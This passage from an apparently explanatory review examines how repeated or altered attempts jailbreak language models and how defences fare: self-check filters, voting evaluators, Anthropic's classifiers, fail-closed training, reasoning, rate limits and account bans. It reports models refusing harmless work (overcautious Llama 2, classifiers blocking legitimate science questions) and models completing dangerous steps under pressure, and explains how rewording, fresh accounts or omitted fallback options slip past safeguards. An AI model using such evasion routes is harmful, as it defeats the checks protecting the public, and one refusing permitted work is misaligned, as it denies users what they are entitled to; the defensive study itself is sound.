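| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Turning off sampling cut SAGE's losses on Llama 3.1 8B by 73%, compared with 14% for the undefended model. At a temperature of 1, each attempt gave the user another chance at both a compliant answer and a mistaken safety judgement. SelfDefend's losses fell less, partly because its design kept the answering model's temperature from affecting its verdict. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between SAGE and SelfDefend was within the margin of error.

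Zhang and colleagues advise developers to screen requests in a separate, deterministic call. They didn't measure how much delay or computing this would add, or how many harmless requests it would refuse. A separate call doesn't guarantee a better judgement. At a temperature of 1, SelfDefend lost more requests than SAGE on both Gemma and Qwen, even though its verdicts were fixed.

A second call to the same model is not enough either. In LLM Self Defense, the model reads the response it has just written and decides whether it is harmful. At a temperature of 1, this check still failed on 88 requests with Llama 3.1 8B, 58 with Gemma and 97 with Qwen.

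Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair SAGE by making the model state a clear verdict after its analysis. They had predicted that this would help, but it made SAGE worse on all four models. On Qwen, the number of broken requests rose from 22 to 86. They can't fully explain the result, but suggest that a self-check works best when the model can deliberate freely.

### Editing the message to get a new verdict

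LlamaGuard-3 almost always gave the same verdict when the prompt didn't change, as a fixed input filter should. In a run on Llama 3.1 8B, it passed 10 of the 100 attack prompts on every attempt and blocked 86 on every attempt. The other four got mixed verdicts.

Changing the wording on each attempt was far more effective. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of making 100 attempts at each request on Llama 3.1 8B, without the attack prompt from the earlier tests.

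| What changed between attempts | Broken with no defence | With SAGE | With LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes (best-of-N) | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 69 | not tested | 52 |

With LlamaGuard-3 in place, a user who only regenerated would have gotten harmful responses to 5 of the 100 requests, and one who reworded the message each time would have gotten them for 52. Without the filter, regenerating alone also worked for 52 requests.

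Only 2.6% of the randomly changed requests got past LlamaGuard-3, but 53 requests had at least one version that did. Most of those still failed because Llama refused them or gave no harmful answer.

Different filters have different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues also tested WildGuard, another classifier, on text they had first cleaned up. WildGuard let through at least one randomly altered version of 93 requests, but a reworded version of only 67. A developer who tested it with rewording alone would underestimate how many requests can get past it.

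Cleaning up the text failed as a defence against random changes in this test. Zhang and colleagues standardised capital letters, spacing and special characters, but the letters inside words stayed scrambled, so every request still had 100 different versions. On its own, the cleaning slightly helped the attacker by raising the undefended model's failure rate from 11.3% to 15.0% per attempt, probably because the model could read the cleaned requests more easily.

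### Voting on a request before the model sees it

Rewording gets past some filters, but a language model can often recognise a harmful request despite scrambled spelling. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this ability to screen best-of-N prompts. An evaluator model reasons about whether a request is dangerous or tries to trick the model, then answers yes or no. This is repeated five times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 25 times with Llama 3 8B, which is less consistent.

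Each yes vote adds 2 to the total and each no vote subtracts 1. The software blocks the request if the total is positive, so two yes votes out of five are enough to block it, as are nine out of 25.

The evaluator's individual answers are random, as in a self-check, but combining them makes the verdict much steadier. Suppose the evaluator recognises a certain harmful request 70% of the time. One vote would miss it 30% of the time, five votes about 3%, and 25 votes less than 0.1%. Regenerating would then rarely change the result. The calculation assumes independent votes, and voting doesn't help if the evaluator consistently misjudges a request.

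Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on unaltered requests and on altered prompts from both the original best-of-N study and their own replication.

| Requests | Number | Blocked with Claude | Blocked with Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts that worked in the original study | 1,045 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Altered prompts that failed on Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | 99.5% | 100% |
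| New random alterations | 1,590 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
| Original harmful requests | 159 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary requests | 250 | 0% | 0.4% |

Llama 3 8B, used as an evaluator, blocked nearly all the prompts that had jailbroken it when it answered directly. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that this filter would make best-of-N jailbreaking about 500 times harder.

That could still leave some requests vulnerable to a very long search. In their repeat of the attack, 3.4% of altered prompts worked on the unfiltered Llama model, and the Llama evaluator let through 0.2% of those. Together these rates imply about one success in 15,000 attempts, though the 0.2% comes from only two misses. If every request were equally vulnerable, 10,000 attempts at each would succeed on about half of them. The real share is probably much lower, because the evaluators' few misses mostly involved a handful of requests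 for offensive or slanted writing.

The false-refusal test is too small for a large product. Claude wrongly refused none of the 250 ordinary requests, but its true false-refusal rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong refusals per million such requests. Armstrong and colleagues didn't report computing costs, but writing five or 25 evaluations for every message would be expensive. They found that about 12 votes were enough for Llama.

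When used as an output filter, the Llama evaluator blocked only 760 of 1,000 responses that an automated judge had marked as jailbroken, though the judge may have been wrong about some of the other 240. The filter also blocked all three responses from prompts that had got past one of the input evaluators, so checking both prompts and responses could be worthwhile.

### The classifiers Anthropic built for Claude

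A trained classifier can produce a score without writing out its reasoning, so it needs much less computation than a panel of votes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples from it, and trained two classifiers on those examples. One checks the request, and the other updates its score after every token of the response and stops the response if the score gets too high.

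Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. For the main test, they paid outside testers to seek answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours. None of the methods in these reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

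Getting an answer to one question is easier than getting answers to all ten. By the same standard, under which an answer needs at least half the relevant detail, more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained an answer to the hardest. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which is far too strict for a real product.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, which covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to below 5%. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more compute. Anthropic later reported in its summary of the classifiers that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak.

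When a filter stops a response partway, the user may already have seen some of it. During the red-team test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a response, which briefly made one tester's method look like a universal jailbreak. Even without such an error, a user who regenerates could collect several partial answers.

### Reading the request and response together

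When input and output classifiers are separate, one checks only the request and the other only the response. An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces that look innocent, or get an answer in a code that makes sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an exchange classifier that closes much of this gap by checking the response together with the request.

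Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen exchanges with one that needs less. In the final version, this is a linear probe that adds almost no compute because it uses activations Claude already computes while writing. The probe sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics rather than jailbreak attempts.

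| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Test attempts | Real requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The costs are relative to the first system in the table. If that system raised the cost of running Claude by roughly the 23.7% reported in 2025, the final version would raise it by less than 1%. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

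The saving is large, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

These tests don't show how often a single harmful question would get an answer after 100 regenerations. The counts leave out any method that worked on five questions or fewer, and the testers changed their prompts during testing. An exchange classifier also checks new text after every regeneration, so its result can change even though the request hasn't. Publishing results by question and number of attempts would show whether the classifier's misses are consistent, like LlamaGuard-3's, or scattered, like SAGE's.

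### Harmless requests that the filters block

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It includes requests the system was right to block, so the false-refusal rate must be lower. But the classifiers covered only a narrow area. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that model's filters target the same four kinds of weapon and sometimes block legitimate requests.

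Newer models have filters for more subjects. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The categories include cyberattacks, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Opus 5.5 has a biology classifier in addition to the cybersecurity one. Anthropic warns that harmless security, life sciences and machine learning work can trigger the classifiers.

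When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%. Still, users would notice interruptions in up to one session in 20, even if a less capable model answers instead.

Averages also don't show how unevenly the interruptions are distributed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in an independent test affected by the safeguards. If blocked questions counted as wrong and were no harder than the rest, the filters must have blocked about 40% of the questions. A scientist could therefore have a much worse experience with the model than the average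 user.

Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology classifier in August. In explaining the change, it described a trade-off between blocking harmless questions and missing harmful ones. Making a filter stricter for everyone would reduce a persistent attacker's chances, but it would also block more harmless questions from honest users. Anthropic can instead temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its policies.

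## Fail-closed alignment: training a model to refuse on every attempt

Training can reduce how often a model produces harmful answers, while a filter can only block them. But most safety training rewards refusals without controlling how the model arrives at them. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (February 2026), Coalson and Hong argue that ordinary refusals are fragile because they often depend on a single internal feature. They propose training the model to refuse through several features that work independently.

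The term "fail-closed" comes from engineering. When the power goes out, an electric door lock fails closed if it stays locked and fails open if it unlocks. Similarly, when a model loses one part of its refusal mechanism, it fails closed if the remaining parts still make it refuse and fails open if it answers.

### Why one feature can decide a refusal

A model's activations are long lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Coalson and Hong average these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtract:

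$$r=\text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}})-\text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

The result *r* is a refusal direction, the kind of feature that abliteration deletes. To remove it from a list of activations *h*, they subtract the part of *h* that points along *r*:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$$

If *r* pointed along the first number in the list, this would set that number to zero and leave the others alone.

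On four open-weight models, at most 2.5% of 200 plain harmful requests succeeded. With this one direction removed, between 60% and 92% succeeded.

A chat user can't edit activations, but the wording of a request can have a similar effect. Coalson and Hong measured six jailbreak methods, and all of them weakened the refusal direction, by up to 83%. One experiment shows that this weakening can cause a model to stop refusing. An attack that reorders the words of a request succeeded 82% of the time on a version of Gemma 2 9B. Restoring the refusal direction during the reply cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%.

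Best-of-N wasn't among the six methods. Random misspellings may weaken the same feature by a different amount on each attempt, so that a long search eventually finds a version that weakens it enough, but the measurements don't cover this.

### Building refusal that survives

Fail-closed training repeats three steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
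2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations at all layers whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In the third step, the model can't rely on its old refusal directions, so it has to develop another way to refuse. The next round finds that one and removes it too. Training is the only time anything is removed, and the finished model runs normally with all its ways of refusing available.

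The third step minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L=-\log P_{\text{removed}}(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{original}}\,\|\,P_{\text{new}})$$

The first term is small when the model refuses with the directions removed. The second measures how much its predictions on harmless requests differ from the original model's, and *λ* sets the weight of this term. On Gemma 2 2B, with *λ* at 0, jailbreaks almost never worked, but the model answered only 41% of harmless requests. With *λ* at 2, it answered 94.5%, and the average attack success rate was only 1.8%. Coalson and Hong used a *λ* of 1.

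On Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0% to only 1%. Coalson and Hong also trained a version by removing only the newest direction in each round. This version also learned several directions, but removing them all raised the success rate to 97%. Having several refusal features is therefore not enough, because they can still depend on one another.

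### Up to 7,200 altered attempts

For the best-of-N test, Coalson and Hong used the original attack software and settings on two small models. They compared fail-closed training with four other trained defences:

- Augmented refusal training uses example replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.
- Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the numbers that represent the request's tokens to provoke a harmful answer, and trains the model to resist.
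- Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same with activations deeper inside the model.
- DeepRefusal removes the model's original refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training, and also trains against prefill.

The table gives the share of requests broken.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 | Gemma 2 2B, 1,200 | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
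| None | 91.4% | 98% | 73.9% | 82% |
| Augmented refusal training | 40.7% | 58% | 7.8% | 12% |
| CAT | 17.3% | 22% | 32.9% | 48% |
| LAT | 9.6% | 20% | 6.0% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% | 7.5% | 12% |

Fail-closed training did best on Llama 2, but DeepRefusal and LAT both beat it on Gemma. The final rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50 requests. If so, the three best defences on Gemma failed on four, five and six requests, which is too close to rank them. The improvement over the undefended models is far too large to be chance.

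The "deeply aligned" Llama 2 in Beyer and colleagues' study also had augmented refusal training, and it failed on 9% of requests after 1,000 attempts with unchanged prompts. The failure rate here was 41% after 1,200 attempts with altered prompts. The requests and judging were different, but the results suggest that a defence can look strong when users regenerate responses and much weaker when they edit their messages.

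### Whether the curve really flattens

Measured every 1,200 attempts, the success rate against the fail-closed Llama 2 was 8.4%, 10.7%, 12.7%, 13.5%, 13.9% and 14.0%. Much of the apparent leveling off near 14% probably comes from how the software calculates the curve.

Each search stops at its first success. To estimate the success rate for fewer attempts, Hughes and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the recorded attempts and average the results. Suppose a request first succeeded on attempt 6,000. After shuffling, that success is equally likely to land at any position, so the request counts as a success within 1,200 attempts in 20% of shuffles and within 4,800 in 80%. A curve calculated this way levels off near the end of the search even if more requests are still succeeding at a steady rate.

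The fractional percentages in the table suggest that Coalson and Hong's figures are averages of this kind, because a simple count of 50 requests could give only even percentages. The Llama 2 figures fit a search in which attacks succeeded on three requests within the first 1,200 attempts and on four more between about 3,000 and 6,500. The unsmoothed rate would then have risen from 6% to 14%, with no clear sign of levelling off. The figures for DeepRefusal on Gemma fit four failures, all in the second half of the search, so its small lead might disappear in a longer search.

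A real limit would require some requests that the model never answers. The fail-closed Llama 2 resisted about 43 of the 50 requests throughout, but 7,200 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about one in 2,400. Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* sets only a minimum difficulty for unbroken requests, since the search never shows how hard they really are. In Biroli's model, a defence against long searches benefits from a wide spread of difficulty, even if a few requests become easier to break. A curve that rises early and then slows would be equally consistent with such a spread and with a hard limit.

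Some of the 14% may also be false alarms, because Coalson and Hong relied on automated judging. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 50,000 would mark about 13% of requests as broken after 7,200 attempts on each.

The test also used only random changes to characters. In a test of SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and colleagues found that extra attempts added 3 percentage points to the success rate when only the surface of the request varied, but 62 points when they combined those changes with a structural disguise. A low best-of-N score therefore doesn't rule out a more effective attack using the same number of attempts.

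### What the model loses

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score in these tests, so Coalson and Hong also counted how many of XSTest's harmless questions each model answered. MT-Bench scores the quality of longer conversations out of 10.

| Defence | XSTest answered, Llama 2 | XSTest answered, Gemma 2 2B | MT-Bench, Llama 2 | MT-Bench, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 98% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
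| Augmented refusal training | 30% | 40% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| CAT | 20% | 64% | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| LAT | 10% | 76% | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepRefusal | 60% | 34% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Fail-closed | 46% | 88% | 5.5 | 6.4 |

DeepRefusal got a better best-of-N score on Gemma, but the model also refused two-thirds of these harmless questions. Fail-closed training preserved much more of Gemma's usefulness, but Llama 2, which was already overcautious, went from answering 72% of them to 46%.

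After fail-closed training, the five models in the main tests answered an average of 80% of XSTest questions, down from 92%. They still answered 97.5% of ordinary requests, down from 98.4%, and their average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by only half a percentage point.

The XSTest result may be too favorable, because the training data included 200 other questions from the same benchmark. The test also used only 50 questions per model, so one question changes the score by two points. A developer would need to test the model on unfamiliar borderline questions, such as those from doctors or security researchers, before relying on the 80% figure.

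### Attackers who adapt

Three of the six attacks in the main tests, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, adapt to the model, unlike best-of-N. Coalson and Hong ran these three afresh against every defended model instead of reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended models. PAIR succeeded on at most 4% of requests to any fail-closed model, but against each rival defence it succeeded on at least 17.5% of requests to one of the five models. The average success rate across all six attacks was 1.6% with fail-closed training and 2.1% with LAT, a difference that could be due to chance.

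None of these attacks used knowledge of how the defence works. An attacker with the model's parameters could look for wording that suppresses every refusal direction at once. The closest test was to find a new refusal direction in each finished model and remove it. Harmful requests then succeeded at most 1.5% of the time on three of the four models, but 17% of the time on the fourth, Llama 3 8B. That model therefore still depended partly on a single feature, even though removing its ten training directions had almost no effect.

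Fail-closed training was less effective against prefill attacks. It cut their average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but they still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefill as well.

### Whether reasoning helps on every attempt

There appears to be no public test of fail-closed training on a frontier model. Coalson and Hong tested no reasoning models, and warn that such models may refuse through mechanisms their method can't find. Most of the evidence on current models is about a different possible defence, reasoning before answering.

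Reasoning gives a model time to recognise a disguised request, but regenerating also produces new reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that outcomes for the same request varied much less when the chain of reasoning was fixed, in all four models tested. The reasoning therefore partly determines the outcome, and a user who regenerates gets a new sample of both.

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* gives the most direct evidence on how many attempts an attack takes. Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. If every attempt at the highest level had the same chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would still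 succeed about 99% of the time.

OpenAI saw attack success fall towards zero mostly on artificial tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with a planted instruction. More reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could reword misuse requests up to 25 times. OpenAI attributes this to ambiguity, because the attacker often found a harmless-looking question whose answer the judge still counted as relevant to the original request.

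Hughes and colleagues reported in a LessWrong discussion that o1-mini failed on 69.2% of requests within 3,000 best-of-N attempts, compared with nearly 90% for GPT-4o mini. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much reasoning helps.

Other studies found that reasoning can make a model easier to attack. In *The Cost of Thinking* (2025), almost every model had a higher attack success rate with its thinking mode on. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that an automated attack that branches and refines its prompts succeeded 63% of the time on reasoning models and 31% of the time on other models. More reasoning doesn't reliably make attacks less successful. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) attacked GPT-5 mini at three effort settings and succeeded most often at "low", which is a higher setting than "minimal".

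Some newer models usually keep refusing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often a model that first refused a dangerous step in a task later completed it under continued pressure. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no separate reasoning stage, also stayed at or below 10%, so such a stage isn't necessary for this kind of persistence. The test only partly covers regeneration, because a user who regenerates discards the earlier refusal.

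The clearest attempt-by-attempt figures for recent frontier models concern prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 controlled a computer with extended thinking, the rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With additional safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

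The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a later test, attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These comparisons don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes in training, and 15 attempts are too few to show what would happen after thousands.

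## Limits on retries, conversations and accounts

Training lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds. A company that runs its own service can also reduce the number of attempts by capping retries, slowing requests, ending conversations or banning accounts.

Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has a 1% chance of success. A user capped at ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting at least one harmful response. If the user can start afresh ten times, with ten attempts each time, the chance rises to 63%.

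| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed has about the same effect as allowing a tenth as many attempts. But a new chat or account resets the limit on attempts, while the lower success rate still applies because the model is the same. The effects of the two measures also multiply. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt and a cap of ten attempts, a user would need 100 new chats or accounts to reach a 63% chance of at least one success.

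A cap on retries does little to stop requests that a model answers on the first or second try. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the power law fitted to the best-of-N results gives a success rate of about 19% after ten altered attempts, while Hughes and colleagues measured 78% after 10,000. A cap of ten would have prevented most of the successes, but ten fresh starts with ten attempts each would have brought the rate back above 40%.

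A cap also needs a rule for what counts as a retry. The software can easily count presses of the regenerate button, but that leaves out edited messages. Counting every rewording of a request is much harder, because the software has to recognise when different messages contain the same request.

### Rate limits

A rate limit avoids that problem by counting all of an account's requests over a set period, whatever they say. The allowance renews, so the limit delays a search without ending it. At *r* attempts a day on each of *m* accounts, a search of *N* attempts takes

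$$\text{days}=\frac{N}{r\,m}$$

With a limit of 100 attempts a day per account, a 10,000-attempt search takes 100 days on one account and ten days on ten accounts. But a user with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a better than even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, which fit in the first day. A limit of five messages a day would stretch those 69 attempts over two weeks, but it would make the product useless to most people.

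Rate limits therefore defend reasonably well against very long searches but poorly against short ones. A limit that counts only refused requests could be much tighter, since honest users usually have few requests refused.

### What Claude's API does with a declined request

When a safety classifier on Claude's API declines a request before Claude has written anything, the developer's program receives an empty response marked as a refusal, usually with the category of harm. Anthropic notes that Claude's own refusals arrive as ordinary text, so a developer who counts only marked refusals will miss them.

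In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests declined before any output or count them against the developer's rate limits, so someone probing the classifiers could send blocked requests without using up any allowance. Anthropic now counts every declined request and charges for some, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". The charge applies to three categories in which it measures few false alarms: biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Refusals for cyber harm remain free if they come before any output.

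The charge for a refused request is too small to deter many attackers. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so a refused request of 400 tokens costs 0.16 cents, and 10,000 of them cost $16. Counting refusals against the rate limit probably matters more, because it slows attackers down.

Developers can also have a declined request retried on another model. The API can use the model Anthropic recommends for that category, or the developer can list up to three models. An honest user whose question was wrongly flagged then gets an answer without having to try again. An attacker also gets another attempt, though often on a less capable model. For some categories, Anthropic recommends no fallback.

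After such a switch, the API records which model answered and sends later turns of that conversation straight to it for about an hour. Anthropic does this to avoid paying for attempts that the first model would probably decline again. It also keeps a flagged conversation away from the stronger model, but only if later requests still include the fallback option, which an attacker can leave out if they write the program that sends the requests.

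### Ending the conversation

A service can also close a conversation to new messages. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that these models could end a chat in its consumer apps as a last resort, after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive user. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as part of its research into possible AI welfare, and described its relevance to safeguards as a secondary benefit.

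Ending a chat barely limits attempts. The user can't send another message in that chat, but can open a new one immediately or edit an earlier message.

Ending a chat only stops the user from asking again after the refusals in that chat, which is usually the least effective way to retry. A persistent user who follows the options on the screen therefore moves to a more effective method.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence. OpenAI may temporarily pause the user's account after several such chats. It is unclear whether a user can still edit earlier messages in a chat that ChatGPT has ended.

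Counting failures across chats makes the limit much harder to reset. Suppose a service ends each chat after ten failed attempts and pauses the account after three ended chats. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the user has a 26% chance of succeeding before the pause. Without the pause, the user could keep opening new chats until an attempt succeeded.

### Looking for repeated violations across chats

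According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained reviewers then examine the surrounding conversation and behaviour over time. OpenAI may respond by closing the account, banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says the company also considers past violations when choosing a penalty. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among the reasons for a warning, and tells users that continued violations can lead to permanent closure.

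OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can take into account in a later chat. The summaries preserve some of the evidence that would otherwise be lost when a user starts a new chat, so they reduce each attempt's chance of success, whereas a cap would only reduce the number of attempts.

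In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If the 52% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%, and someone who keeps trying would be much more likely to get an unsafe response in the first case. The summaries cover only those two kinds of risk. OpenAI has said it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but until then the system won't write a summary when someone retries a request for malware in a new chat.

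Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking as a reason to keep records, explaining in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". One oddly spelled message could be a typo, but hundreds of variations on it are hard to explain that way.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those from most business customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extended the policy to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Some organisations can still use Fable models without retention.

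According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to detect violations, and its staff may review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. For Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google also describes turning logged text into anonymised "shingles". In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters that software compares to find nearly identical texts.

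Google doesn't specify how it uses the shingles, but the technique would easily catch someone who resends the same prompt. Randomly altered versions of a prompt would be much harder to match. If each word has a 70% chance of staying the same in each version, a given run of five words will be unchanged in both of two altered versions only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Shorter shingles would match more often, but would also match more unrelated requests.

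The table compares how long the companies keep text for abuse detection and what repeated violations can lead to.

| Service | Records kept | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safety summaries, for an unspecified "limited time" | Warning, suspension, closure, bans on the user's other accounts |
| Claude's most capable models | Prompts and outputs, 30 days | Warning, ban |
| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs, 55 days | Usage limits, suspension, closure |
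| Google Cloud, other Google models | Prompts under investigation, up to 90 days | Suspension or termination |

Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations in its consumer products may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, not just on their access to a chatbot.

Limits are also harder to apply when companies build apps on these models, because thousands of people may share one developer account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for API customers to thresholds across the entire account. OpenAI asks developers to attach a separate safety identifier to each person's requests, so that it can block one person without cutting off the others. If a developer doesn't do this, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation's access to certain models after too much suspicious cyber activity.

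A blocked person could still get a new identifier by registering with the app again. OpenAI's *Safety checks* therefore tells developers to prevent this, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

### Banned users who return

A ban limits attempts only if the user can't easily get another account. Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the account banned before the next one. The chance *s* of succeeding before the ban is

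$$s=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 5%, *s* is about 17%, so an attacker would need six accounts on average. Training that cut *p* to 0.1% would raise the average to 51. The formula assumes the company acts immediately. If a reviewer takes a day to reach the case, a program could send thousands more requests.

One banned ChatGPT user, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, is known to have had a second account (WTOP, *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then examined it. They found no sign of credible and imminent planning, so OpenAI didn't contact the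 police.

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts, but it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. O’Leary promised to strengthen the detection system and said that, under its newer rules, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police.

The case shows that a person banned for violent content could keep using ChatGPT undetected. It isn't evidence about repeated attempts, because O'Leary didn't describe what the attacker had asked from either account or whether ChatGPT had refused. A single case also can't show how often banned users return. To measure that, a company would have to publish how many new accounts it links to earlier bans, and the count would still omit any accounts it failed to detect.

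### What people do after a refusal

The right limit on retries depends on how honest users respond to refusals. A cap of five would inconvenience few people if most give up after one more try, but it would block a lot of legitimate work if many regenerate a dozen times until a harmless question is answered.

It is unclear whether any published study of chat logs measures this. A related study, *MonitrLLM* (2026), looked at follow-up messages in a pilot with volunteers but didn't measure refusals or regenerations. People followed up in 80% of coding and debugging conversations, which averaged 5.3 turns, and in 69% of writing and editing conversations, which averaged 5.9.

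After a poor answer, the participants gave up, switched tools or spent more turns trying to fix it. One sent 16 follow-up messages and still rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Such persistence is normal, so a long run of retries is weak evidence of bad intent unless the requests themselves are harmful.

A more useful study would follow each refused request and record whether the user regenerated, edited, opened a new chat or stopped. It would also need people to judge whether the original request was harmful. Companies have the logs for such a study and could publish the totals without releasing any conversations.

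### Wrongful bans and privacy

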